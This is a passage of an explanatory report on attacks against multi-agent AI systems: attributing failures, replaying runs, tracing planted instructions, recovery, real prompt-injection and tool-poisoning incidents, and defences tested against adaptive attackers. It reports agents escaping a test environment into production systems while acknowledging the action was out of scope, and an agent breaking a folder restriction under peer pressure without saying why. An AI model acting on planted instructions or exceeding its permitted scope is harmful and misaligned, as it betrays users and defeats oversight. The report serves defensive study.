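Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the errors in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly split the log in half and kept the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The table gives the average accuracy over both kinds of system, weighted equally, with and without access to the correct answer to the task.

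| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Naming the agent is easier than finding the step, partly because an agent may act many times. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. The best method for finding the step beat guessing by less than three percentage points. When GPT-4o did not have the correct answer, all three methods did worse than guessing on the generated teams. An investigator who doesn't know what the supplier's score should have been is in the same position.

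None of the failures in Who&When is an attack, and every label names an agent. If an attacker forges a tool output, it may be that no agent made a mistake. A method built for Who&When would have to blame the risk agent for reporting what it received, or another agent for not checking it.

### Better logs and newer benchmarks

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers can't reliably find the cause in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, because the logs contain what agents wrote but not what they received. Its own benchmark, TraceElephant, has complete records of 220 failures from three systems, all of which researchers can rerun. One of the three is a single coding agent.

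The best method on TraceElephant used an agent that searched the records and then tested possible causes by rerunning the system. It correctly identified the component at fault in 66.7% of cases and the step at fault in 33.3%. Without reruns, the figures were 65.9% and 30.3%. Also removing the agents' inputs and the description of the system lowered them to 54% and 17%. Complete records therefore helped much more than reruns. In all these tests, the method had the correct answer to the task.

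TraceElephant has its own rule for assigning blame to an agent that fails to catch another agent's invented fact: if its job was to check that fact, it is responsible for the failure. This makes sense for a developer who wants to repair the system, but after an attack it could direct attention to the checker instead of the forged record.

Accuracy on the original Who&When remains low as well. In tests for *DeFA* (2026), three models that read the log one step at a time found the right step in 22.3% to 27.2% of cases. They came within three steps of it in about 60%, which could still save an investigator time on a long log.

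Who&When Pro, a much larger successor, avoids guesswork about labels. According to *ReCast* (2026), its creators put one controlled error into each successful run and kept the run only if it then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures with a known cause. But an artificial error can leave other clues to where it was inserted. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that models trained on the labels for one agent system beat GPT-4.1 by 41 percentage points, largely by detecting where the agent's written reasoning stopped. When the researchers added more reasoning after that point, the trained models lost up to 99 points. High scores on such benchmarks may therefore not carry over to real failures, let alone attacks.

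### Tracing deliberate attacks

Some recent tools do trace attacks. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a suspicious tool call, such as one that deletes a file, and finds the user request that came before it. It uses the agent's recorded reasoning to work out which results led to which later calls, then checks whether the request justified each call's action, target and limits. It follows the unjustified calls back to the content that contained the planted instruction.

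Yao and colleagues tested the tool on logs of successful attacks mixed with 9,000 harmless tool calls. The tool found the call that introduced the attacker's instruction in 94.17% of cases. This accuracy is far higher than for ordinary failures, probably because the task is easier. The investigator already has one suspicious action to start from, and an attacker's instructions often lead to actions that the user never requested.

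The method wouldn't help much with the forged score, because looking up a score and paying an invoice are both normal parts of the task, so no call departs from the request. Yao and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't change the logs, and they exclude attacks that don't lead to a tool call.

*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) looks for the function call in an application's code that first let in the malicious content. In its main example, a research application wrote a report with false information about Nvidia's share price. The application's log was enough to rule out the web pages and the possibility that the model had made the information up, which left the knowledge base. But the log didn't record individual function calls, so the analyst still had 1,518 candidates in the code.

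The tool Origin groups parts of the code by the kind of source they handle, so that an analyst can ask only about calls that read the knowledge base. It found the right call in all eight attacks studied, across five applications. If the application logged the file name at that call, the company can remove the poisoned file. Otherwise, the developers at least learn what to log next time. Origin works only on applications whose code fixes the order of the steps, and eight cases are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

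### Replay with one component replaced

In a replay, the investigator changes one component of a past run and checks whether the decision changes. For the invoice, this would involve five steps:

1. Restore the system to the moment before the suspected step.
2. Run it unchanged to check that it still approves the payment.
3. Replace one component, such as the tool output of 34 with a verified 62, or the risk agent's prompt with the approved version.
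4. Let all later agents run again, because their work may depend on the change.
5. Repeat both versions and compare how often they approve.

The effect of component c is then

P(approval | original c) − P(approval | replaced c)

If an honest agent received a forged score, replacing the tool output should stop the payment, but replacing the prompt should not. If the agent's altered prompt made it ignore the tool, the reverse should be true. *HARP* makes a similar comparison in its paired runs, but the researchers already knew what they had changed.

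A replay can find a change that corrects the decision without finding the source of the error, because an effective correction need not address the earliest cause (*ReplayRCA*, 2026). The orchestrator's limit in the invoice system is an example. A successful correction also doesn't show whether the false value came from an attacker or a software fault. Determining that requires other evidence, such as a record of who logged in and changed the data.

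A model may decide differently each time it runs, so one replay proves little. If the original version approves in 90% of runs and the replacement in 80%, detecting the difference takes about 200 runs of each, by the formula from the previous section. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore repeats a step many times and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) that this method's author validated it only on two artificial models with known causes.

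The restored system may also differ from the original in ways that are easy to miss. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test system whose tools sometimes fail at random. Copies restored from the same state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run for 9 of the states when tools failed 5% of the time and for 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states lacked the position in the random number sequence, and restoring it made all 24 match the original run. The test used a fixed program instead of a language model, and the final result never changed, so it's unclear how often such differences would mislead an investigator.

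**Changed or hidden state.** By the time anyone investigates, the database may have changed and the attacker may have taken down the web page. The investigator also has to simulate the payment tool so that each replay doesn't send another $48,000. Recorded tool outputs help, but after a correction an agent may make a tool call whose output nobody recorded. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) say in *Who Broke the System?* that replay can give unstable answers in multi-agent systems because one correction often changes later prompts, tool results and coordination.

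Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the declared settings, 42 replays passed all the checks, compared with 68 when the random-number generator was reset before every step. Most of the extra failures under the declared settings were differences in printed text, such as the expiry time of a login token, and the databases still matched. In one case, however, both versions passed every check but held different login tokens, which the checks did not cover. As a result, the same added program could change a playlist in one version but got an authorisation error in the other.

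**Joint causes.** Suppose the attacker forged the tool output and also rewrote the risk agent's prompt so that it always reports 34:

| Tool output | Risk agent's prompt | Reported score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged | Altered | 34 | Pay |
| True | Altered | 34 | Pay |
| Forged | Approved | 34 | Pay |
| True | Approved | 62 | Refuse |

Restoring either component alone changes nothing, so an investigator who tests them separately could conclude that neither was responsible. When an attack needs two changes, undoing either one stops it, so the same tests could lead the investigator to blame both. Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide credit, can handle both cases. They average each component's effect over every order in which the investigator could restore the components. In the table, only the second restoration has an effect, whichever component comes second, so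 each component gets a value of ½.

The cost grows quickly, because ten suspected components have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. At 20 runs each, an exact calculation would take 20,480 replays.

### What provenance adds and what logs need

Provenance records can narrow down the possible sources before anyone replays a run. In their survey, Yang and colleagues recommend a graph that links each input, message, memory entry, tool result and action to whatever it depended on. Of the 20 evaluation studies in the survey that used full traces, only one reported such a graph. Such a graph would show how the false score could have reached the orchestrator, but Yang and colleagues stress that a replay or a similar test is still needed to show that the score caused the payment.

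Summaries make the graph much less useful. Suppose the retrieval agent reads 12 documents and writes that the supplier has no open disputes. If the log records only that the sentence came from a context with 12 documents, any of the 12 could be the source. If the risk agent combines three such summaries, there may be 36 possible sources. A record that links each claim to a particular document and version avoids this, as long as the program stores the link outside the text, where a later summary can't drop it. User interfaces can also make the source harder to find. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that they reduce the agents' complex histories to a single timeline, in which poisoned memories are hard to spot.

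A log that supports both tracing and replay would need to contain at least:

- each agent's complete input and output at every step, not just its final message;
- raw tool outputs with the tool's name, inputs and status, and any signature;
- the versions of models, system prompts, tools and routing rules;
- every memory read and write, with the source of the text;
- enough of the system's state to restore it, including random-number settings and login tokens.

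In TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues record most of the first three items. The last two matter more for replay and recovery. Cai and colleagues note that companies often disable complete logging because it adds overhead and raises privacy concerns. A full log of the invoice system would contain bank details and possibly passwords, so the company would have to protect it as carefully as the system itself.

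### Recovery after the source is found

Once a company finds the source, it knows what to stop using, but the attack's effects may already have spread. Yang and colleagues distinguish containment, which stops further harm, from recovery. To recover, a company has to find everything that came from the compromised source, withdraw any permissions granted because of it, repair the stored data and verify that the system is safe again. They found that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention and containment.

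In an example attack from Yao and colleagues, a web page gets an agent to register the attacker's access key for a code repository and later to clear its own working memory. Deleting the page isn't enough, because the key would stay in place. The company also has to revoke the key and check what happened in the repository, and it can learn about the key only from a log that the agent couldn't erase.

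In the invoice system, investigators have to trace the false record forwards to everything that used it. Correcting the record doesn't correct a summary in the retrieval agent's memory, a copy in a shared file or a note that the supplier is reliable. An agent could read any of these next month and approve another payment. Restoring all memories from an old backup would remove them, but it would also remove everything the agents have correctly learned since. Deleting only the affected entries requires knowing where each entry came from, even if an agent has reworded it.

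The company also needs to review past decisions. Suppose someone altered the risk agent's prompt on 3 March and the company notices on 20 March, after 340 payments. It can rerun those invoices with the approved prompt and the logged tool outputs, then investigate any payments the agent now refuses. If the attacker forged supplier records instead, the company must get the data again from a source it trusts before rerunning the invoices. Some payments may be impossible to recover.

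## Have such attacks happened outside the laboratory?

Real attackers have planted instructions for AI agents, and researchers have made agents in a commercial product recruit each other for an attack. But there seems to be no public report of an attacker secretly changing a decision in a working multi-agent system, as happens in the invoice example.

### Demonstrations on real products and protocols

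The clearest demonstration of agents recruiting each other is an attack on ServiceNow's Now Assist agents, which the security firm AppOmni described in November 2025. Many large companies use ServiceNow's software to handle support requests. In the attack, a user with few rights writes an instruction into a record, such as a support ticket. Later, a user with more rights asks an agent to process the ticket. This agent lacks the tools to carry out the instruction, so it recruits a more powerful agent from the same team.

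AppOmni got ServiceNow's agents to change records and email their contents to an outsider, even with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection switched on. By default, the agents belonged to one team, could find each other and acted with the rights of the user who had started the task. ServiceNow replied that it had designed the agents to work this way, and it clarified its documentation. Customers therefore have to protect themselves through their settings, for example by putting powerful agents in separate teams or requiring a person to approve those agents' actions.

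Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack by a compromised agent in October 2025 and named it "agent session smuggling". Two agents can exchange many messages in one session of the A2A protocol, so a malicious agent can add its own questions and requests before it returns the answer it was asked for.

In Unit 42's demonstration, a financial assistant asked a research assistant for market news. The research assistant's follow-up questions led the financial assistant to reveal its system prompt, its tools and its earlier conversation with the user. In a second version, the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user hadn't asked for. An ordinary user interface would probably show only the final answer. Unit 42 built both agents itself, so the test shows what A2A allows but not how well any company's product would resist such an attack.

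Other demonstrations needed only one agent. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes an attack that Invariant Labs published in April 2025. A user had connected an agent to WhatsApp and to a tool offering a random fact of the day. The second tool's description later changed to include an instruction to send the user's conversations to the attacker's phone number. The agent did so with the legitimate WhatsApp tool, which the user had already approved.

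Microsoft (2026) described AutoJack, an attack in which a web page can run code on the computer that hosts a browsing agent. The target was AutoGen Studio, a research prototype for building multi-agent systems. Programs often accept requests from others on the same computer, on the assumption that outsiders can't send any. That assumption fails when an agent reads the open web and sends requests to these programs.

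### The October 2026 findings

In October 2026, several news sites reported on work by Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher. According to Infobae, he had spent five months finding flaws in systems used by organisations such as JPMorgan Chase, the security company Rapid7, the database company Weaviate and French government bodies. A Russian report, *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, adds Google and the US federal government to the list. Both reports describe malicious instructions that pass from one agent to the next.

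The official vulnerability records describe something narrower. The most serious flaw with a public record was in MCP Toolbox, Google's software for connecting agents to databases. Google's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), which credits Mohiuddin with the discovery, explains how it worked:

1. Someone asks the toolbox to fetch data from a web service and supplies part of the address.
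2. The toolbox checks that part of the address and sends the request.
3. The web service redirects the request to a different address.
4. The toolbox follows the redirect without checking where it leads, which may be a server inside the company's network.

This is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker uses one server to reach others the attacker can't contact directly. The attacker can supply the address themselves or plant text that makes a model supply it, and neither method requires a second agent.

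The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation of the flaw as of 31 July 2026. Google rated it 8.0 out of 10, or "high", taking into account that nobody had reported an exploit, according to *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026) in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. exploitDog's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) lists a score of 6.1, which isn't directly comparable because it uses an older version of the scale.

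The Rapid7 flaw was much less serious. *Rapid7 — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories* lists it as an injection flaw in the lookup of an export's status. For comparison, the table also includes a flaw that AWS's advisory *CVE-2026-18655* (2026) attributes to prompt injection. The Google fix is the one Antipov (2026) gives in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*.

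| Product | What an attacker could do | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google MCP Toolbox, 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 | Send requests to internal servers | 8.0, high | Version 1.5.0 |
| Rapid7 Bulk Export MCP | Insert text into a data query | 2.7, low | Fixed in September 2026 |
| AWS Amazon MQ MCP Server, before 2.0.24 | Obtain login credentials or access tokens | "Important" (AWS's label) | Version 2.0.24 |

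All three flaws are in a single MCP server, the program that gives an agent access to a tool. They show what a hijacked agent could have reached through that server, but they don't show that an instruction ever passed through a chain of agents at one of these companies. The news reports give no severity rating or fix for the systems linked to JPMorgan Chase, Weaviate and the two governments.

### Is "protocol pivoting" new?

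Mohiuddin calls his type of attack "protocol pivoting". *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a preprint from May, defines it as an attack that enters through one protocol, exploits the trust between protocols and gains abilities that are available only through another. It gives three scenarios:

- An attacker enters through a tool connected by MCP and gains rights over other agents through A2A.
- A malicious agent impersonates a trusted one over A2A and gains access to tools through MCP.
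- Text that arrives through one protocol changes what an agent does in another.

Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec objects that this is essentially a form of prompt injection. He has a point, because the attack starts with a model following a planted instruction. Passing such an instruction from one agent to another isn't new either. Triedman and colleagues had already measured how often this led a second agent to run malicious code.

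The new name may still be useful because it draws attention to the gap between protocols. Developers who see only a prompt injection problem may concentrate on making models ignore planted text. Google's fix instead restricts which network addresses the toolbox may contact, so it helps even when a model has been fooled. Prompt injection alone can't explain this flaw, because an attacker who could call the toolbox directly didn't need to fool a model.

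Evidence that protocol pivoting works in deployed systems is limited. Mohiuddin has also written an Internet-Draft, a type of proposal that anyone can submit to the body that develops internet standards. In it, he describes a scanner for flaws like the one in Google's toolbox. The scanner found the flaw in test programs built to contain it, but Mohiuddin leaves validation on production systems to future work.

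### How common are planted instructions?

In April 2026, Google published a study of planted instructions in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. SC Media reports that Google found instructions ranging from harmless pranks to attempts to steal data, and that malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. We can't tell from that increase how common malicious attempts are.

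Some of the instructions were for search engine optimisation, presumably meant to make AI systems favour particular sites or products. They are the closest thing in the public record to an attempt at covert degradation, because an agent that followed one would still give a normal-looking recommendation. But these findings don't show how many agents followed the instructions or whether anyone made a worse decision as a result.

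According to SmarterArticles, the security company Check Point's detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all the prompts it observed. Many of these may be false alarms. A steady rate of false alarms wouldn't explain the increase, but a change in the detector or in Check Point's customers might.

Attackers also publish their own tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports on an Ox Security study of 542,207 open-source components. Of the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious, 22% involved prompt injection or malicious tool descriptions. Of the flagged agent skills, which are packages that teach an agent a task, 26% did, and 44% contained instructions to send data out. These percentages are shares of the flagged components, not of all the components studied.

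Ox also found that 82% of them were malicious from the first version it observed. A company that compares each new version with the last would miss these, because they never had a clean version to compare against.

### Attacks by real adversaries

The security company Forever Security says it caught a real attack on a customer's computer and stopped it before it did any meaningful damage. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the attacker used a file called AGENTS.md, which normally contains instructions for a coding agent working on a project. This one was in the Downloads folder and looked like ordinary engineering notes, but it contained instructions to install malware and send out the user's login tokens.

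The company reproduced the attack on two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code. It couldn't establish how the file had arrived but suspects that a compromised website made the browser download it. There is no patch because the agents are supposed to follow such files. Forever Security advises users not to start an agent in the Downloads folder and to keep approval prompts and sandboxes on. The attack involved one agent and was aimed at theft.

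Liu, Shou and colleagues found malicious routers being offered to the public. This is the closest real case to message tampering, although the routers sat between agents and their models rather than between one agent and another.

In one serious incident, many agents influenced each other, but apparently no outside attacker was involved. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Laurmaa, in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, hundreds of them had turned a shared software cache into a message board. One wrote that the attack was outside the permitted scope but that it should continue, partly because its peers were doing the same. The incident shows that messages between agents can contribute to harm on real systems, but not that an outsider could have steered the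 group by changing one message.

### Why covert cases may be missing from the record

These cases involve stolen data, unauthorised actions, malicious code or flaws that could have allowed any of these. None is a documented case of an attacker secretly making a multi-agent system's decision worse.

Attackers may prefer to steal credentials because these are useful against many targets, whereas changing a risk score requires knowing how a particular company uses it. SC Media's article, by an author at the security company Sophos, also describes the threat from indirect prompt injection as still mostly theoretical, because the best-known examples are demonstrations by researchers.

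It is also possible that covert attacks have happened and nobody reported them. For a case to become public, someone has to notice the bad decision, trace it to an attack and publish the finding. Suppose the chances of these three steps are 10%, 20% and 50%. Only 1% of covert attacks would then become public. If p is the chance that one attack becomes public and n is the number of attacks, the chance of seeing no reports is

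(1 − p)^n

If each covert attack had a 1% chance of becoming public, the chance of seeing no reports after 100 attacks would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. It would take about 300 attacks for that chance to fall below 5%. If 20% of thefts became public, 14 thefts would be enough. These probabilities are invented, and real cases aren't independent, but the calculation shows why the lack of reports is much weaker evidence against covert attacks than against theft.

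An agent's own log may not help with the second step. Laurmaa and his colleagues at Check Point gave an agent a report to write for a finance team, but the file it needed was in a folder it was forbidden to open. The agent could read messages from ten teammates, which the researchers had written in advance. When the teammates argued for breaking the rule, violations fell from 33% to between 9% and 17%. But violations rose when the agent saw teammates change their minds, from 44% with no changes to 98% with eight. In more than 400 violations, the agent never gave a teammate's behaviour as a reason.

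This experiment used a single model-driven agent, and opening a forbidden folder is easier to notice than a slightly wrong score. In the invoice system, a company that discovered the bad payment might read the risk agent's explanation, find no mention of outside influence and record the case as a mistake by the model.

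## Can models be made to ignore planted instructions?

Most of the attacks that begin with a planted instruction work only if a model follows it. Developers have therefore tried to make models treat instructions in a web page or a tool output as ordinary text. The newest models do this much better than those in most of the experiments described so far. In the invoice example, a retrieval agent using one of these newer models would probably ignore the sentence telling it to report the disputes as settled and pass on all three.

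### How the main approaches work

One approach ranks the sources of instructions by authority. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an "instruction hierarchy" in which system and developer instructions outrank the user's, and third-party content should not redirect the agent beyond the user's request. The model learns this ranking in training and tends to follow it, but software does not enforce it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the previous generation resisted attacks typed into a chat better than attacks that arrived through tools and external content.

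A ranking helps only if the model can tell where each piece of text came from, so some developers mark the source. In spotlighting, the program adds markers that separate trusted from untrusted text. Microsoft uses this method, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both methods take little work because the developer changes only the prompt.

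Training on attacks changes the model itself. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe two common methods. In the first, the developer records the actions a_1 … a_T that an agent takes to complete a task without any attack. The developer then plants an instruction in the tool outputs, which turns the context at step t into H′_t, and trains the model to minimise

L = −[log p(a_1 | H′_1) + … + log p(a_T | H′_T)]

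where p is the probability that the model gives to an action. The loss is lowest when the model acts as if nobody had planted anything. In the other method, reinforcement learning, the model chooses its own actions and receives the reward

r = U × (1 − A)

where U is 1 if it completes the user's task and A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's.

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and put a classifier in front of it, a separate and usually smaller model that reads incoming text and blocks whatever looks like an attack. Some classifiers check the agent's actions instead. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes one that screens a coding agent's actions before they run.

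### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get harmful content out of a model. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had tested against fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated attacks.

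Nasr and colleagues instead revised their attacks after seeing how each defence responded. They used several automated methods, including reinforcement learning and a search in which a model rewrites the most promising texts. They also held a contest with more than 500 people. The automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The table gives the results for some of the defences against prompt injection.

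| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Marks text or repeats the request | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer responses that follow the user | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

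The two prompt-based defences had let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks, and Meta SecAlign 2%. One text that got past prompt sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a required step in the user's task, much like the false errors described earlier. Repeating the user's request doesn't help when the attacker's task appears to be part of it. Many of the texts that fooled classifiers looked like ordinary office notes, and a classifier strict enough to catch them would also block many harmless notes.

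MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the tool outputs. If the agent still makes the same tool call, the call probably came from a planted instruction. An attacker who knows this can write an instruction that applies only when the agent isn't summarising.

These rates are for an attacker with plenty of computing power and feedback. The search against the classifiers also received their confidence scores. Somebody who sends a company one email and never sees the result is in a much weaker position. The defences were also tested on different benchmarks, so the rates don't show which defence is best.

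The choice of attack still matters when the attacker has fewer tries. *AutoDojo* (2026) gave every attack the same limited number of tries. Against DataFilter, which tries to remove planted instructions from data, the best earlier attack succeeded 5.7% of the time and the paper's new attack succeeded 33.4% of the time. A developer who tested only the earlier attacks would have underestimated the risk.

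### Why a larger pile of attacks can give less protection

Developers now use automated tools to find attacks for training. He and colleagues tested whether training with the tool that finds the most attacks gives a better defence. They used two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to attack two small open-weight models on 560 practice tasks, and kept every attack that worked. They then retrained each model on each tool's collection, either by having it imitate clean runs or by reinforcement learning.

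The retrained models were tested on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent work, against three attacks that weren't in the training data. One attack was fixed, and the other two could make about 250 attempts per task. The table gives each model's result against whichever attack worked best.

| Model and training | Attacks from RL-Hammer | Hijacked | Attacks from PISmith | Hijacked |
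|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement learning | 4,282 | 27.5% | 7,132 | 47.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, imitation | 4,282 | 15.0% | 7,132 | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 1,671 | 25.0% | 1,783 | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 1,671 | 15.0% | 1,783 | 20.0% |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four cases. He and colleagues think this is because the tools repeat themselves. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can earn the same reward by reusing the trick on all the other tasks. Both tools have some incentive for variety, but only in wording. The model therefore trains on thousands of versions of a few tricks and remains vulnerable to others.

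The 40 tasks alone are weak evidence for this. The largest gap is 19 hijacked tasks against 11, and the other three gaps are one or two tasks. The two Llama collections also differ in size by only 7%. In the case with the largest gap, the more resistant model also completed fewer harmless tasks (54.64% compared with 60.82%), so it may have become worse at following instructions generally.

A second test supports the explanation more directly. The researchers had a model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, and they condensed the descriptions into a list of strategies. Another model rated from 0 to 1 how well the list explained attacks from a different source. RL-Hammer's list levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen and 0.35 for Llama, and PISmith's stopped improving after about 50 training steps. The team's own tool, PIPETTE, gives an extra reward

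r = S × (1 − E)

where S is 1 if the attack works and E is how well the known strategies explain it. Its lists reached about 0.60 and 0.77. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, nobody has compared these ratings with human judgement.

PIPETTE also gives the agent feedback on individual words of its output and trains it to check whether each action serves the user's request. The usual reward is 0 whether the agent obeys the attacker or gives up on the user's task, so the agent can't tell from the reward which mistake it made. After ordinary retraining, Llama completed 15.46% to 29.90% of harmless tasks, down from 40.21%.

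With this training, fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Adaptive attacks succeeded on 0% to 10% of the 40 tasks, depending on the model attacked. The adaptive attackers used a model with only 4 billion parameters, and a stronger one might well do better. Qwen completed slightly more harmless tasks after the training (64.95%) than before (61.86%). In one test under attack, it finished the user's task 58.10% of the time with PIPETTE and 16.19% with PromptGuard, which discards the whole document when it flags one.

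### What developers report about the newest models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in October that the cheaper Haiku 5.5 had improved too. The table gives figures for Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and some older models. The Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 figures come from the Opus 5 system card, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

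| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark, OpenAI's figures | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | Gray Swan benchmark, OpenAI's figures | 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker | 1 | 0.21% |

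Gray Swan, a security firm, collects attacks on AI agents. The benchmark for Astra consisted of 1,810 attacks collected by April 2026, months before the model's release. The 15 attempts were drawn from this existing collection, so the attacker did not learn from Astra's responses between attempts. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that an adaptive attacker might do better.

The figures also don't show how the two companies' models compare. Anthropic's card reports a rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI's reports 27.0%, so the two tests must have differed.

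A different weakness of OpenAI's own test is that it uses GPT-Red, the automated attacker the company also trains its models against. Astra may therefore have learned to resist the strategies GPT-Red uses most in particular, and PIPETTE's results suggest that this is a real possibility.

Anthropic has published some results with an adaptive attacker, but for older models. In browser tests with 100 attempts per environment, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% succeeded with improved safeguards around it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own software. Even if these scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate would be 2.3%.

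In one of OpenAI's tests, an agent with a browsing task could find a message board where other agents had left instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time and Astra never did. But the user hadn't asked for any contact with other agents, so ignoring the board was always right. OpenAI notes that its measurements don't cover communication between agents working for the same user in its coding tool, Codex.

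### When the agent should believe the message

An agent in a multi-agent system has to act on much of what other agents write. For example, the risk agent should reassess a supplier when the orchestrator asks it to, and if it reports a score of 31, the orchestrator should use that score. A developer could rank the orchestrator's messages above those of the specialist agents, but the ranking would only settle which instructions take priority, and the orchestrator still couldn't tell from it whether 31 is the right score.

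Training models to ignore planted instructions therefore protects a team mainly at the agent that reads the outside text. The attack ends if the retrieval agent ignores the attacker's sentence, but if it obeys even once, the risk agent receives a false statement from another agent, with no planted instruction in it to ignore.

A model that resists planted instructions can still accept false data, so forged data bypasses even the first agent's defences. Claude Opus 4.8 rarely followed planted instructions on the Gray Swan benchmark, but in Yang and colleagues' tests it often abandoned correct answers when shown false search results.

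This progress may even help an attacker who rewrites an agent's system prompt. A model that follows its system prompt more reliably will also follow an altered one more reliably, unless it recognises the harm. Huang and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o already suggested this. An instruction to ignore small payment disputes, for example, doesn't look harmful. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5, tested as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, refused even openly malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

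### Which earlier results still hold

The success rates from 2024 and 2025 are most doubtful for attacks that needed an agent to obey text from outside. Better resistance to planted instructions makes little difference to attacks that used false data, altered system prompts, or changes made to the model's output after it had finished writing.

| Earlier finding | What the attack needs | On the newest models |
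|---|---|---|
| Instructions in tool outputs (Xiong and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues) | An agent that obeys outside text | Rates probably much lower |
| Control-flow hijacking (Triedman and colleagues) | An agent that passes on the attacker's request | Rates probably much lower |
| Self-copying instructions (Lee and Tiwari) | Several agents that obey and copy | Rates probably much lower |
| Agent-in-the-Middle persuasion | An agent that accepts a colleague's argument | Uncertain |
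| Altered system prompts (Huang and colleagues; Xie and colleagues) | An agent that follows its own instructions | Probably still works |
| False tool outputs (Yang and colleagues) | An agent that relies on its data | Still works on several 2026 models |
| Responses changed by a router (Luo and colleagues) | Access to the text after the model writes it | Unaffected |

Even in the first three rows, the system cards may make teams look safer than they are, because their main prompt-injection tests don't measure how instructions pass through a team. For example, a company that tested only a single GPT-5.4 agent on Malla and Siby's fake login page would have badly underestimated the risk to a team.

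## What can be enforced outside the models?

Even a well-trained model may sometimes follow a planted instruction, but ordinary software can limit what it can do. A retrieval agent with no payment tool can't pay anybody, whatever it reads. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) contrasts such limits with a line in a system prompt that tells an agent to ask before deleting files. A model can ignore that line, whereas a program between the agent and its tools applies the same rule every time. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, likewise argues for separating agents from their users, tools and each other by structure instead of relying on prompts alone.

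### Tool rights for each role

The simplest control is a list of permitted tools for each agent. The program that runs the agents holds the list and blocks calls to any other tool. In the invoice system, the retrieval agent may read the supplier database, and only the orchestrator may make payments.

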